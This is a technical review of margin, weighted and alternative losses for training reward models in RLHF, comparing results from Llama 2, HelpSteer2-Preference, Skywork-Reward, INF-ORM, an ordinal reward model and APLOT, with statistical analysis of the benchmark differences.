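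Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, which would be surprising if the method had no effect. But 19 of the gains were below one point, and some came from only a few test pairs. On OASST1, one of the six datasets, the largest model gained 0.65 points, or about six of the 952 test pairs. The 6.3-point gain for Pythia-410M on HH is far larger than any other and may be due more to a poorly trained baseline than to the method. Qin and colleagues note that the benefit may level off as models grow.

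They also used their reward models for best-of-N sampling, with N from 2 to 256. All the reward models achieved win rates above 50%, but a larger N didn't always help. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at N = 64 for the Pythia-410M reward model and at N = 8 for Pythia-2.8B.

Qin and colleagues observed that more accurate reward models tend to have wider score gaps, and that training with margins also widens the gaps. They took this as support for margins. But the first observation comes from comparing models that differ in what they have learned, whereas a margin widens gaps by design, so wider gaps in a model trained with a margin do not show that it discriminates better.

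### Was saturation the problem?

The Llama 2 margin helped, possibly because it kept up the training signal on pairs that the model had stopped learning from under the plain loss, or because the ratings added information about which comparisons should count more. Meta's experiment can't separate these explanations because every margin in it depends on a rating.

The second explanation doesn't depend on saturation. When the two responses in a pair have equal scores, the large margin gives a pair rated "significantly better" a push of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for a pair rated as a near-tie. Clear pairs therefore have almost twice the influence from the first step of training, before any score gap has widened. Annotators also agree more often on clear pairs, so giving those pairs more influence could improve accuracy by itself.

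The choice of optimizer strengthens this reading. Meta and Qin and colleagues both used AdamW, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the signal fades equally on all pairs, AdamW partly makes up for it, so a margin mainly changes which pairs contribute most to an update.

Fading gradients were probably not the main obstacle, either. Meta trained its reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting. Qin and colleagues found that the plain loss left most score gaps close to zero, where its gradient is still large, so those pairs were failing to separate for some other reason, such as noisy labels or a model too weak to distinguish the responses.

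*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested margins on pairs with strong preferences, where saturation should do the most harm. Training loss fell faster on these pairs than on the rest, while validation loss rose. Adding only a margin brought minor improvements, which the paper attributes to the already large preference differences. Soft labels, which replace a certain preference with a probability below 1 and so reduce the target reward gap, seemed to help by slowing the fall in training loss. Combining them with a margin worked particularly well, so margins may still help on these pairs.

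Meta's safety reward model provides better evidence that extra labels help. Meta added a second loss term that trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.5%, a larger gain than the margin gave the helpfulness model, and the share of unsafe responses it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) compared ways of using strength ratings on two other datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The margin loss beat the weighted loss in only 5 of 12 comparisons of overall benchmark scores. If the subtraction itself were what mattered, the margin loss would probably have won more often. The comparisons had no plain-loss baseline, so they don't show how much either method gained from the ratings.

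They object that Llama 2's margins are arbitrary, since nothing in the data determines that "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3. Their alternative learns thresholds on the score gap that separate adjacent ratings. On 448 test pairs with seven possible ratings, it predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time. When they fitted thresholds to a reward model already trained with the margin loss, accuracy was 16.1%, barely above the 14.3% expected from random guessing.

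That result casts doubt on Meta's original aim of making score gaps reflect preference strength. But the result is not conclusive, because the same procedure gave 10.9% for a model trained with the weighted loss. That score is below random guessing, which suggests that the fitting worked badly.

The strongest evidence that margins help by countering saturation is Qin and colleagues' batch margin, which improves accuracy without any information about preference strength. But it adds training pressure only to pairs with below-average reward gaps, including pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Its gains could therefore come mostly from the extra weight on hard pairs rather than from reduced saturation.

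A cleaner test would be to shuffle the ratings among the pairs before setting the margins, which would keep the margins as large as before but remove their information about individual pairs. If the gain remained, the ratings could not be its source. If it disappeared, the half-point gain in Llama 2 would be evidence that the ratings are useful, not evidence for saturation. Neither Meta nor Qin and colleagues reported such a test, but on the evidence they did report, the ratings are the more likely explanation for the gain in Llama 2.

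## HelpSteer2-Preference: plain, margin and weighted losses on the same data

Meta's experiment could not show whether the margin helped by keeping up the training signal or by passing on the annotators' ratings. Using the same ratings in a loss without a margin helps separate these explanations. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained reward models on the same pairs with the plain loss, Meta's margin loss and their own weighted loss, which uses the ratings without a margin. The weighted loss scored highest on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark. The margin loss matched the plain loss overall but scored differently on individual categories.

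### The pairs and their strength labels

Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Each had to choose the better response, with no ties allowed, and rate it as slightly better (strength 1), better (2) or much better (3). For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings that agreed most and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three ratings were still far apart, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

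Filtering raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreements, but the remaining labels are probably much cleaner than those in older datasets.

The annotators' guidelines based strength largely on correctness and following instructions. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied to pairs in which only one response was correct, only one followed all the instructions, or one was much more readable. An excellent answer could therefore get a low strength when preferred to a competent one. About 43% of the pairs that remained after filtering had a strength of 1.

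### Three ways to use the same label

All the models were scalar reward models built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With Δ for the score gap and m for the strength, the losses are:

- plain: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- weighted: −m log σ(Δ)

The margins of 1, 2 and 3 match Llama 2's large setting, except that no pair here has a margin of zero. Giving a pair a weight of 3 in the weighted loss is like putting three copies of it in the training data.

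The two uses of the label affect different pairs. The table gives the push on a pair's score gap.

| Score gap | Margin, slightly better | Margin, much better | Weight, slightly better | Weight, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

A margin makes preference strength matter most on pairs that the model already has right, and hardly at all on pairs that it has badly wrong. A weight gives a "much better" pair three times the gradient of a "slightly better" pair with the same reward gap, whatever the size of that gap. The weight does little against saturation, because on well-separated pairs a weight of 3 has the same effect as a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1.

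A weight also distorts the scores less than a margin does when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer response A and every label has a weight of 3, the weight cancels out and the best gap stays at 0.85, whereas a margin of 3 would move it to 3.29. If A's supporters call it much better while B's supporters call B only slightly better, the best gap under the weighted loss is ln((0.7 × 3)/(0.3 × 1)) = 1.95. The gap widens because the stronger preferences are on one side, and the loss doesn't require a gap of any fixed size.

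The weights are still a guess. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nothing in the data determines whether a strong preference should count two or three times as much as a weak one, and they make the same objection to margins.

### Scores by category

These are the RewardBench scores, in percent, of the models that Wang and colleagues trained directly from Llama. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores.

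| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Adding the margin left the total score unchanged but shifted the category scores. Safety rose by 4.1 points, while Reasoning fell by 3.1 and Chat-Hard by 1.8. Some or all of these shifts may be due to chance, so they don't yet show that the margin improves safety while weakening reasoning and the ability to tell good answers from great ones.

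An accuracy of p measured on n pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, the squared standard errors add. The category sizes give the following estimates of the standard errors, in percentage points.

| Category | Test pairs | Margin minus plain | Weighted minus plain | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
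| Chat-Hard | 456 | −1.8 | +3.2 | 2.6 |
| Safety | 740 | +4.1 | +2.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | −3.1 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Overall | 2,985 | 0.0 | +1.2 | 0.8 |

The figure for Reasoning accounts for its 447 mathematics pairs having the same total weight as its 984 coding pairs, and assumes similar accuracy on both.

The margin shifts the Safety score by about three standard errors and the Reasoning score by about four, too much to attribute to the choice of test pairs. Its shifts in Chat and Chat-Hard, which amount to two and eight pairs, are well within the noise. The weighted loss's overall gain is 1.5 standard errors, which is at most weak evidence of a real improvement.

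These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because all the models were scored on the same pairs. The standard error of the difference between two models therefore depends on how many pairs they disagree on. If they disagree on 10% of the Chat-Hard pairs, it is 1.5 points instead of 2.6. The margin loss's drop of 1.8 points would still be unconvincing, but the weighted loss's gain of 3.2 would be about two standard errors. Wang and colleagues report category scores rather than results for each pair, so the actual rate of disagreement is unknown.

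### Learning rates and checkpoints

Sampling error accounts for chance in the choice of test questions but not in training. The three models also weren't trained in quite the same way. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss and reported the best, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the plain loss and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the other two.

Both models with the lower learning rate did better than the plain model on Safety and worse on Reasoning, the two shifts that passed the statistical check. The published scores can't rule out that the learning rate caused part of this pattern.

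They also chose each reported checkpoint by its overall RewardBench score. Up to four checkpoints were eligible for each learning rate, so each row of the table shows the best of up to 12 candidates. A runner-up with almost the same overall score could have had different category scores. Training was also short, at about 53 updates for one pass over 6,766 pairs in batches of 128.

The categories also may not measure what their names suggest. The dataset excludes unsafe content, so the reward models learned nothing directly about refusing dangerous requests, and any change in their Safety scores is a side effect of training on ordinary helpfulness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right and wrong solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs present their final answers in different formats, so a model can gain or lose points by reacting to the format.

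### The same losses from a better starting point

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison from a different starting model. They had already trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, using a squared-error loss, and it scored 93.0 overall. They then trained it further on the preference pairs with each loss. This time all three losses did best with the same learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, which removes one of the problems above.

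| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Weighted | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

From the new starting point, the margin loss scores 0.4 points higher than the plain loss on Reasoning and 0.9 higher on Chat-Hard, whereas before it scored lower on both. Its Safety gain shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.3. If margins generally traded reasoning for safety, some of that trade should have remained after the starting point changed, so the earlier shifts more likely came from those particular training runs.

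The weighted loss's advantage holds up better. It beat the plain loss by 1.2 points overall in the first comparison and 1.0 in the second, and its gains on Chat-Hard were 3.2 and 2.8 points. The two comparisons share their test pairs, so they aren't independent samples, but together they make it less likely that a lucky training run explains the advantage. Only the weighted loss improved on the starting model.

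Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the loss function. After RewardBench's maintainers found 42 training prompts that shared a seven-word sequence with benchmark prompts, Wang and colleagues removed those prompts and retrained the weighted model. Its overall score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, and its Reasoning score fell by 0.6 points. Some of the drop could come from losing an unfair advantage, though many of the overlaps came only from similar prompt templates. Either way, the overall drop of 0.4 points is larger than the margin loss's 0.3-point lead over the plain loss.

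The second comparison is also the better test of saturation. The starting model had learned to predict helpfulness ratings, which track preference strength closely. Most "slightly better" pairs have ratings one point apart, and 93% of the strong preferences have ratings three or four points apart. If the model had learned the ratings well, its score gaps on these pairs were close to 1 and 3. The plain loss would then give a "much better" pair a push of only 0.05, while the margin loss would give it 0.50. Margins are meant for this situation, and the margin loss gained 0.3 points. The weighted loss, with a push of 0.14 on the same pair, gained 1.0.

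The actual gaps were probably smaller than the rating differences, because models trained with squared error tend to predict values close to the average, so saturation was probably milder than these figures suggest. Even so, the result fits the reading of Llama 2 in which the ratings matter more than the extra pressure. Afsharrad and colleagues' later comparisons of the two losses weakly support the same reading.

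### The case against high losses on correct pairs

To explain why the weighted loss did better, Wang and colleagues calculated each loss for some hypothetical pairs. These are their figures for pairs labeled "much better", rounded to two decimals.

| Score gap | Plain | Margin, m = 3 | Weighted, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
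| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the top row, the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives the human choice a 95% probability at that gap, but the margin loss is still −log σ(3 − 3) = ln 2 = 0.69, the same as the plain loss at a probability of 50%. With a gap of 1, the ranking is still correct, but the margin loss rises to 2.13.

The gradient of the margin loss always widens a pair's gap in favor of the chosen response. Wang and colleagues' argument that losses this high could push a model away from correct predictions is therefore mistaken about the pair itself, if taken literally.

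But all the pairs update the same model weights, so a pair with a large gradient reduces the influence of the others. The paper's full set of examples has eight pairs, four of them correctly ordered. Those four account for 34% of the summed gradient sizes under the margin loss and 16% under either the plain or the weighted loss. AdamW rescales the updates, so a pair's share of the total matters more than the absolute size of its gradient. A margin therefore shifts training from correcting wrongly ordered pairs toward widening the reward gap in correctly ordered ones, which can leave other pairs in the wrong order.

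Whether that is a flaw depends on how the scores will be used. Widening the gap between two responses that are already in the right order doesn't raise pairwise accuracy, so it doesn't improve the RewardBench result unless it also helps the model order other pairs. Someone who plans to train a policy on the difference in scores would want a "much better" response to score far above its rival, and would see the high loss as the purpose of the margin, a view that RewardBench can't confirm or refute.

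Wang and colleagues also expect labeling mistakes to do less harm under the weighted loss. Annotators are more likely to pick the wrong response when the difference is slight, and slight preferences get the lowest weight. If a mislabeled pair has a gap of −3, its push under the weighted loss is 0.95 when the label says "slightly better" and 2.86 when it says "much better". Under the margin loss, the two pushes are 0.98 and 1.00, so doubtful labels count almost as much as strong ones. The argument is sound, but the filtering had already removed many of the doubtful labels, so the weighting has fewer mistakes to offset. The weighted loss also triples the effect of the rare strong label that is wrong.

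### How close Chat-Hard comes to excellence

Wang and colleagues describe Chat-Hard as a comparison of good responses with great ones. Among the RewardBench categories, it is therefore the best test of whether a margin helps or harms a model's ability to recognize outstanding responses.

The description fits only a small part of Chat-Hard. Lambert and colleagues count 319 of the 456 pairs as trick pairs, in which the losing response usually answers a slightly different request. Only 37 pairs compare a response rated 7 or 8 out of 10 with one rated 5 or 6. Chat-Hard therefore mostly measures whether a model gives lower scores to responses that don't follow the instructions. This may be why the weighted loss did well on it, since the annotators gave their strongest labels to pairs that differed in this way.

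The labels are also a problem, because GPT-4 rather than a person picked the better response in 176 of the pairs, including all 37 of the rated ones. Wang and colleagues found that their best model came within about 2 points of a leading competitor, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the subsets with human labels, but was 11 to 19 points behind on those with GPT-4 labels. They suspect that the competitor had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

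The paper's best model got 28 of the 37 rated pairs right (76%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points). The paper doesn't report this score for the plain and margin models, and with so few pairs, those scores would reveal little. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether margins help or hurt with excellence in the narrow sense.

### Policies and later reward models

Wang and colleagues also trained language models with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by a GPT-4 model, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% intervals extending more than 2 points either way. Wang and colleagues present the weighted version as the best of the three, but differences this small don't support a ranking. For reinforcement learning, they used their best reward model, which they had trained with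 the weighted loss, and in one test an older reward model trained on ratings. It is unknown how a policy trained with the margin reward model would have performed.

In October 2024, the best of these models led the RewardBench leaderboard with 94.1. Within eight months, much of the same team had given up on the benchmark. *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls it no longer relevant because the top models had passed 95% and because of flaws such as the mathematics formats and GPT-4's labels.

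They kept the weighted loss, however, for all their new scalar reward models, citing the 2024 comparison. The new dataset was more than four times as large, with over 40,000 pairs. The data seems to have mattered more than the loss. With the same loss and base model, accuracy on RM-Bench ranged from 73.5% after training on coding pairs alone to 82.4% after training on the multilingual pairs. The older HelpSteer2 pairs gave 77.3%. In the 2024 study, changing the loss had moved the RewardBench total by about a point.

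The team also used GRPO to train generative reward models to predict preference strength. The model outputs a helpfulness score for each response and rates the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Its reward falls as these numbers get further from the human ones. If people called Response 1 slightly better and the model rates it much better, the model loses two points. A margin bonus would instead reward the exaggeration. The best of these models reached 84.2% on RM-Bench, 1.8 points above the best scalar model, but needed more than 100 times as much computation to judge a response.

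Later that year, the team dropped preference strength. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether a single response meets a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy of information. The labels are yes or no, partly because people use graded scales differently. The researchers extracted these labels from written feedback and discarded cases where a principle was only partly met. They report that such models can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses, and score up to 86.2% on RM-Bench.

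## Skywork-Reward: several margin losses tested against the plain loss

NVIDIA's comparison relied on annotators' strength ratings, which most preference datasets lack. Without ratings, a developer who wants wider score gaps has to apply the same change to every pair. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried seven alternative losses of this kind and concluded that the plain loss was the best overall, but in their results several of the alternatives did about as well.

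### Pairs chosen to be clear

The training data consisted of 81,973 pairs from public datasets. About 73% came from Magpie, a collection in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the responses. For each prompt, an existing reward model called ArmoRM scored five responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. The two responses in each pair are therefore far apart, at least by ArmoRM's scores. Liu and colleagues ranked these pairs by the average score of the two responses, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics and coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest.

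The other pairs came from HelpSteer2 (7,221), a safety dataset (6,709) and 8,504 from OffsetBias, whose rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors. From the safety data, the team kept only adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. Training on all the adversarial pairs had hurt the model's general judgment more than it helped with safety.

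Skywork-Reward trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B but compared the losses only on Gemma. Training took two passes over the data, or about 1,280 updates.

### What each loss does to a separated pair

Here p is σ(Δ), the probability the model gives to the human choice. The table shows six of the alternatives and the push each one gives at three score gaps. Liu and colleagues don't report their values for γ, m, t and T, so the values here are illustrative.

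| Loss | Formula | Gap −3 | Gap 0 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 1.13 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Focal with penalty, γ = 2 | −(1 − 2 max(p − 0.5, 0))^γ log p | 0.95 | 0.50 to 1.19 | 0.001 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | max(0, m − Δ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin MSE, m = 1 | (Δ − m)² | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Tempered log, t = −1 | (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t) | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.043 |
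| Temperature, T = 2 | −log σ(Δ/T) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.091 |

Skywork-Reward presents all of these losses as ways to widen the gap, but they treat separated pairs very differently. Focal loss comes from image classification, where it concentrates training on hard examples. At a gap of 3 with γ = 2, its push is about 150 times weaker than the plain loss's, so it makes saturation worse. Focal loss with a penalty discourages near-ties because its push jumps from 0.50 to 1.19 once a pair is in the right order, but the push then fades almost as fast as it does without the penalty.

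Hinge loss stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards once the gap reaches the margin, while margin MSE, a squared error, shrinks any gap larger than the margin. Tempered log loss has little effect on pairs the model already separates well. It also has little effect on pairs the model gets badly wrong, which could help if many of those are mislabeled.

A temperature above 1 keeps training pushing the scores apart for longer, but it mainly changes their scale. With T = 2, a model that doubles all its scores has exactly the loss it had at T = 1, so the best possible ranking is the same.

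The seventh alternative, cross-entropy, is −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r)), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. It pushes every chosen score up and every rejected score down, toward opposite sides of zero, regardless of the gap between them. If the scores are 7 and 4, the gradient still pushes the rejected score down with magnitude 0.98. If they are 1.5 and −1.5, which is the same gap, the gradient on each score has magnitude 0.18.

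Neither Llama 2's loss, −log σ(Δ − m), nor a weighted loss was in the comparison.

### Results by category

These are the RewardBench scores, in percent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
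| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin MSE | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The plain loss has the highest average but doesn't lead in any category, and only cross-entropy does worse on Reasoning. Its narrow lead over the temperature and focal losses comes from Chat, where 1.5 points is about five of the 358 pairs. Without Chat, the temperature loss would average 93.6, focal 93.4 and plain 93.2.

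The standard error of the difference between two averages is about 0.7 points, estimated from the category sizes. It would be about 0.4 points even if two models disagreed on only 3% of the pairs. The plain loss leads the temperature, focal and hinge losses by 0.1 to 0.5 points, which is too little to establish a ranking. Cross-entropy is clearly worse than the plain loss, and margin MSE probably is too.

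Cross-entropy's low Chat score may come from its requirement that the better of two poor answers score above zero and the worse of two excellent answers score below it. The plain loss has no such requirement, because it isn't affected by anything that raises or lowers both scores for a prompt, such as the difficulty of the question.

Training also varies between runs, and Liu and colleagues report only one run per loss. Their loss comparison used the original data, including about 5,000 pairs whose prompts may have overlapped with RewardBench. When they retrained the plain model without these pairs, its average RewardBench score rose by 0.5 points, with changes of −1.5 on Chat-Hard, +1.0 on Safety and +2.0 on Reasoning. This modest change in the data changed the scores as much as replacing the plain loss with the hinge loss did.

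It is also unclear whether the team tuned the alternatives, because the paper describes no search over margins, temperatures or learning rates for each loss. Tuning matters most for the hinge loss, which depends on a margin that the plain loss doesn't have. For a pair with a gap of 3, a margin of 1 gives no gradient, while a margin of 5 gives the full gradient.

The paper's introduction nevertheless states that the plain loss "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. A fairer summary is that none of them clearly beat it in the settings tried.

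The focal result is more informative about saturation. Any positive γ weakens the gradient on well-separated pairs, yet the focal model finished within 0.2 points of the model trained with the plain loss. If the shrinking gradient were limiting accuracy, making it shrink faster should have noticeably reduced accuracy. A very small γ could also explain the result, since the focal loss would then have been almost the same as the plain loss.

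### Weights of 1, 3 and 10

infly soon used the dataset used to retrain Skywork-Reward to train a model that does use preference strength, the *INF Outcome Reward Model*, built on Llama-3.1-70B. According to its model card, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each chosen response as slightly better, better or much better than the rejected one. The developers first gave these grades weights of 1, 2 and 3, as in NVIDIA's weighted loss. They then changed the weights to 1, 3 and 10 and reported better performance, without figures.

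infly calls the weight a "magnitude", but later work calls it a margin. It multiplies the loss, and the difference is easy to see at a gap of 3.

| Loss | Push at gap 0 | Push at gap 3 | Share left at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.047 | 9% |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 9% |
| Weight of 10 | 5.00 | 0.47 | 9% |
| Margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 52% |
| Margin of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

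A weight of 10 and a margin of 3 give a separated pair nearly the same push. But the push with the weight starts to fade at the same gap as it would without the weight, and it has lost the same share by a gap of 3. The weight only makes the push need a larger gap to fall to any particular level.

In December 2024, INF-ORM led the RewardBench leaderboard with 95.1. Little of that result can be credited to the weights. The developers also added a layer to the part of the model that outputs the score and averaged the parameters of two trained networks. Before averaging, the two networks scored 94.3 and 94.4. The Skywork model trained on the same pairs with the plain loss had scored 94.3 with a base model less than half the size.

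### An ordinal model and its weighted baseline

A direct comparison of this weighting with the plain loss appeared in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), where it serves as a baseline for a new kind of reward model. The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) gives each response a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to those digits as its next token. If s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

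−log P(s_c > s_r),

with the two scores treated as independent. When the model is in use, a response's score is the average of the nine scores weighted by their probabilities.

This loss can saturate while the gap between scores is still narrow. If the model puts all its probability on a score of 6 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one, then P(s_c > s_r) = 1 and the loss is zero. The paper argues that training pushes scores toward the ends of the scale. But its own derivation shows that moving some of the chosen response's probability from score k to k + 1 raises P(s_c > s_r) only in proportion to the rejected response's probability at k, so the push disappears once the two distributions stop overlapping.

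A second version, region flooding tuning (RgFT), also uses labels for absolute quality. It pushes the scores of bad responses toward 1–3, normal ones toward 4–6 and good ones toward 7–9. The weighted baseline uses the same labels to give each pair a weight of 1 if its responses have the same label, 3 if their labels are adjacent and 10 if one is good and the other bad.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 31,000 role-playing examples that human experts labeled, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of general preference data. The test set had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The table shows pairwise accuracy, how often the top-scored response was good, how often it was at least not bad, and how often the bottom-scored response was bad, all in percent.

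| Training data and method | Pairs | Top is good | Top is not bad | Bottom is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, plain | 70.4 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 83.6 | 63.5 |
| Role-play, weighted | 71.0 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 84.2 | 64.2 |
| Role-play, OPRM | 71.3 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 84.1 | 64.3 |
| Role-play, OPRM with RgFT | 72.1 | 50.7 | 53.6 | 85.1 | 65.4 |
| Mixed, plain | 73.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 86.0 | 66.3 |
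| Mixed, weighted | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 87.2 | 67.9 |
| Mixed, OPRM | 74.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 87.8 | 68.1 |
| Mixed, OPRM with RgFT | 75.8 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 89.9 | 70.2 |

The weighted loss beat the plain loss on every measure, by an average of 0.7 points with role-play data and 1.6 with mixed data. But the measures all come from the same responses, and the largest gain, 2.2 points, is only 11 questions. The weighted model also had quality labels that the plain model lacked. As with Llama 2, this extra information could explain the gain without a longer-lasting signal.

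The paper doesn't test the weighted baseline on public benchmarks. Replacing OPRM's loss with the plain loss lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's scores on those benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Adding the quality labels had mixed effects at that size. Accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers that can be checked, rose from 66.1% to 67.3%, while the RewardBench score fell from 91.3 to 88.9, mostly because the Reasoning score dropped from 96.7 to 88.4. The researchers suspect noise in the labels for general data, which came mainly from GPT-4o.

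### Two explanations for the null result

Good data may explain Skywork's result. If the labels are right and the pairs are clear, a model trained with the plain loss may already learn everything about order that the dataset contains, leaving little for a margin to add. In Skywork's tests, changing the data affected scores much more than changing the loss did. With the plain loss, Gemma-2-27B scored 88.1 after training on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs and 93.8 after training on the selected 80,000. On Chat-Hard, the score rose from 71.7 to 91.4.

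In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same team (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained eight reward models with only the plain loss. The best model trained only on the team's 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the retrained Gemma model. Another, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. In a test of one round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which the team says may be random variation, and filtering by people added 2.3. In 2024, the plain loss had also beaten the temperature loss by 0.1 points, though on a single benchmark.

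Part of the curation targeted pairs that a margin neglects. The team searched for new training pairs similar to those the current reward model misranked or was unsure about. They retrieved up to eight for each misranked pair and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each of the others. Since 1 − p is also the size of the plain loss's gradient with respect to the reward gap, a pair with a gap of 3 brought in only one new pair. The method adds harder pairs because the model can learn little more from those it already separates well.

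The V2 team didn't test a margin, so none of this shows that one would be useless on good data. They note that Gemma-based models with modified losses fell behind the original on average, but limit that claim to this model family. One of those models trailed by only 0.2 points.

The other explanation is that pairwise accuracy doesn't change when the gap widens between responses that are already in the right order. Llama 2's margin spread out the scores but barely changed accuracy, and some of Skywork's alternatives may have done the same. Liu and colleagues published no score gaps for any of the losses, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

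Results on RewardBench 2's ties domain, where the score does depend on the size of the gaps, give some support to the second. The best of the eight V2 models averages 86.5 on the whole benchmark, well above INF-ORM's 76.5, but it scores lower on ties, 83.9 against 86.2. INF-ORM is almost nine times as large, so its weighted loss may have nothing to do with its higher ties score. Still, the V2 model is much more accurate overall without having the best-proportioned score gaps.

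## APLOT and other margins set pair by pair

A margin that is the same for every pair does not account for how much the two responses differ in quality. Suppose one pair is a near-tie with a true gap of 0.2, and another has a true gap of 4. With a margin of 1, the push stays at 0.5 or more until the learned gap reaches 1, which is five times the near-tie's true gap but only a quarter of the clear pair's. A larger margin helps the clear pair but pushes the near-tie's rewards even further apart.

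Llama 2 avoided this by using human ratings. Later methods set each pair's margin from other information, but they differ in which pairs get the largest margins.

### How APLOT sets each margin

In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) give the largest margins to hard pairs, where the two responses are similar in meaning, or where the reward model scores them close together or in the wrong order. They argue that the plain loss lets a model overfit easy pairs while barely separating similar responses.

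The method works on one batch of pairs at a time:

1. The model scores every response. Its internal state at the last token also serves as a summary of the response's meaning. The similarity S of two responses is the cosine similarity of these states, which is at most 1.
2. The method compares each chosen response i with every rejected response j in the batch, including those that answer other prompts. Each comparison has a cost, C_ij = γS_ij + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)), where r is a score and γ is 0.5. The cost is high when the responses are similar or the chosen one doesn't score much higher.
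3. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, spreads each chosen response's weight over the rejected ones. An extra term keeps the weights from concentrating on a single match.
4. The margin μ_i is the weighted sum of the costs for chosen response i. The loss is −log σ(Δ_i − μ_i).

The effect is easiest to see if we set each pair's margin equal to the cost of its own two responses. The similarities and gaps below are illustrative.

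| Pair | Similarity | Gap | Margin | Push, plain | Push, adaptive margin | Push, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, tied | 0.95 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Different, well separated | 0.60 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
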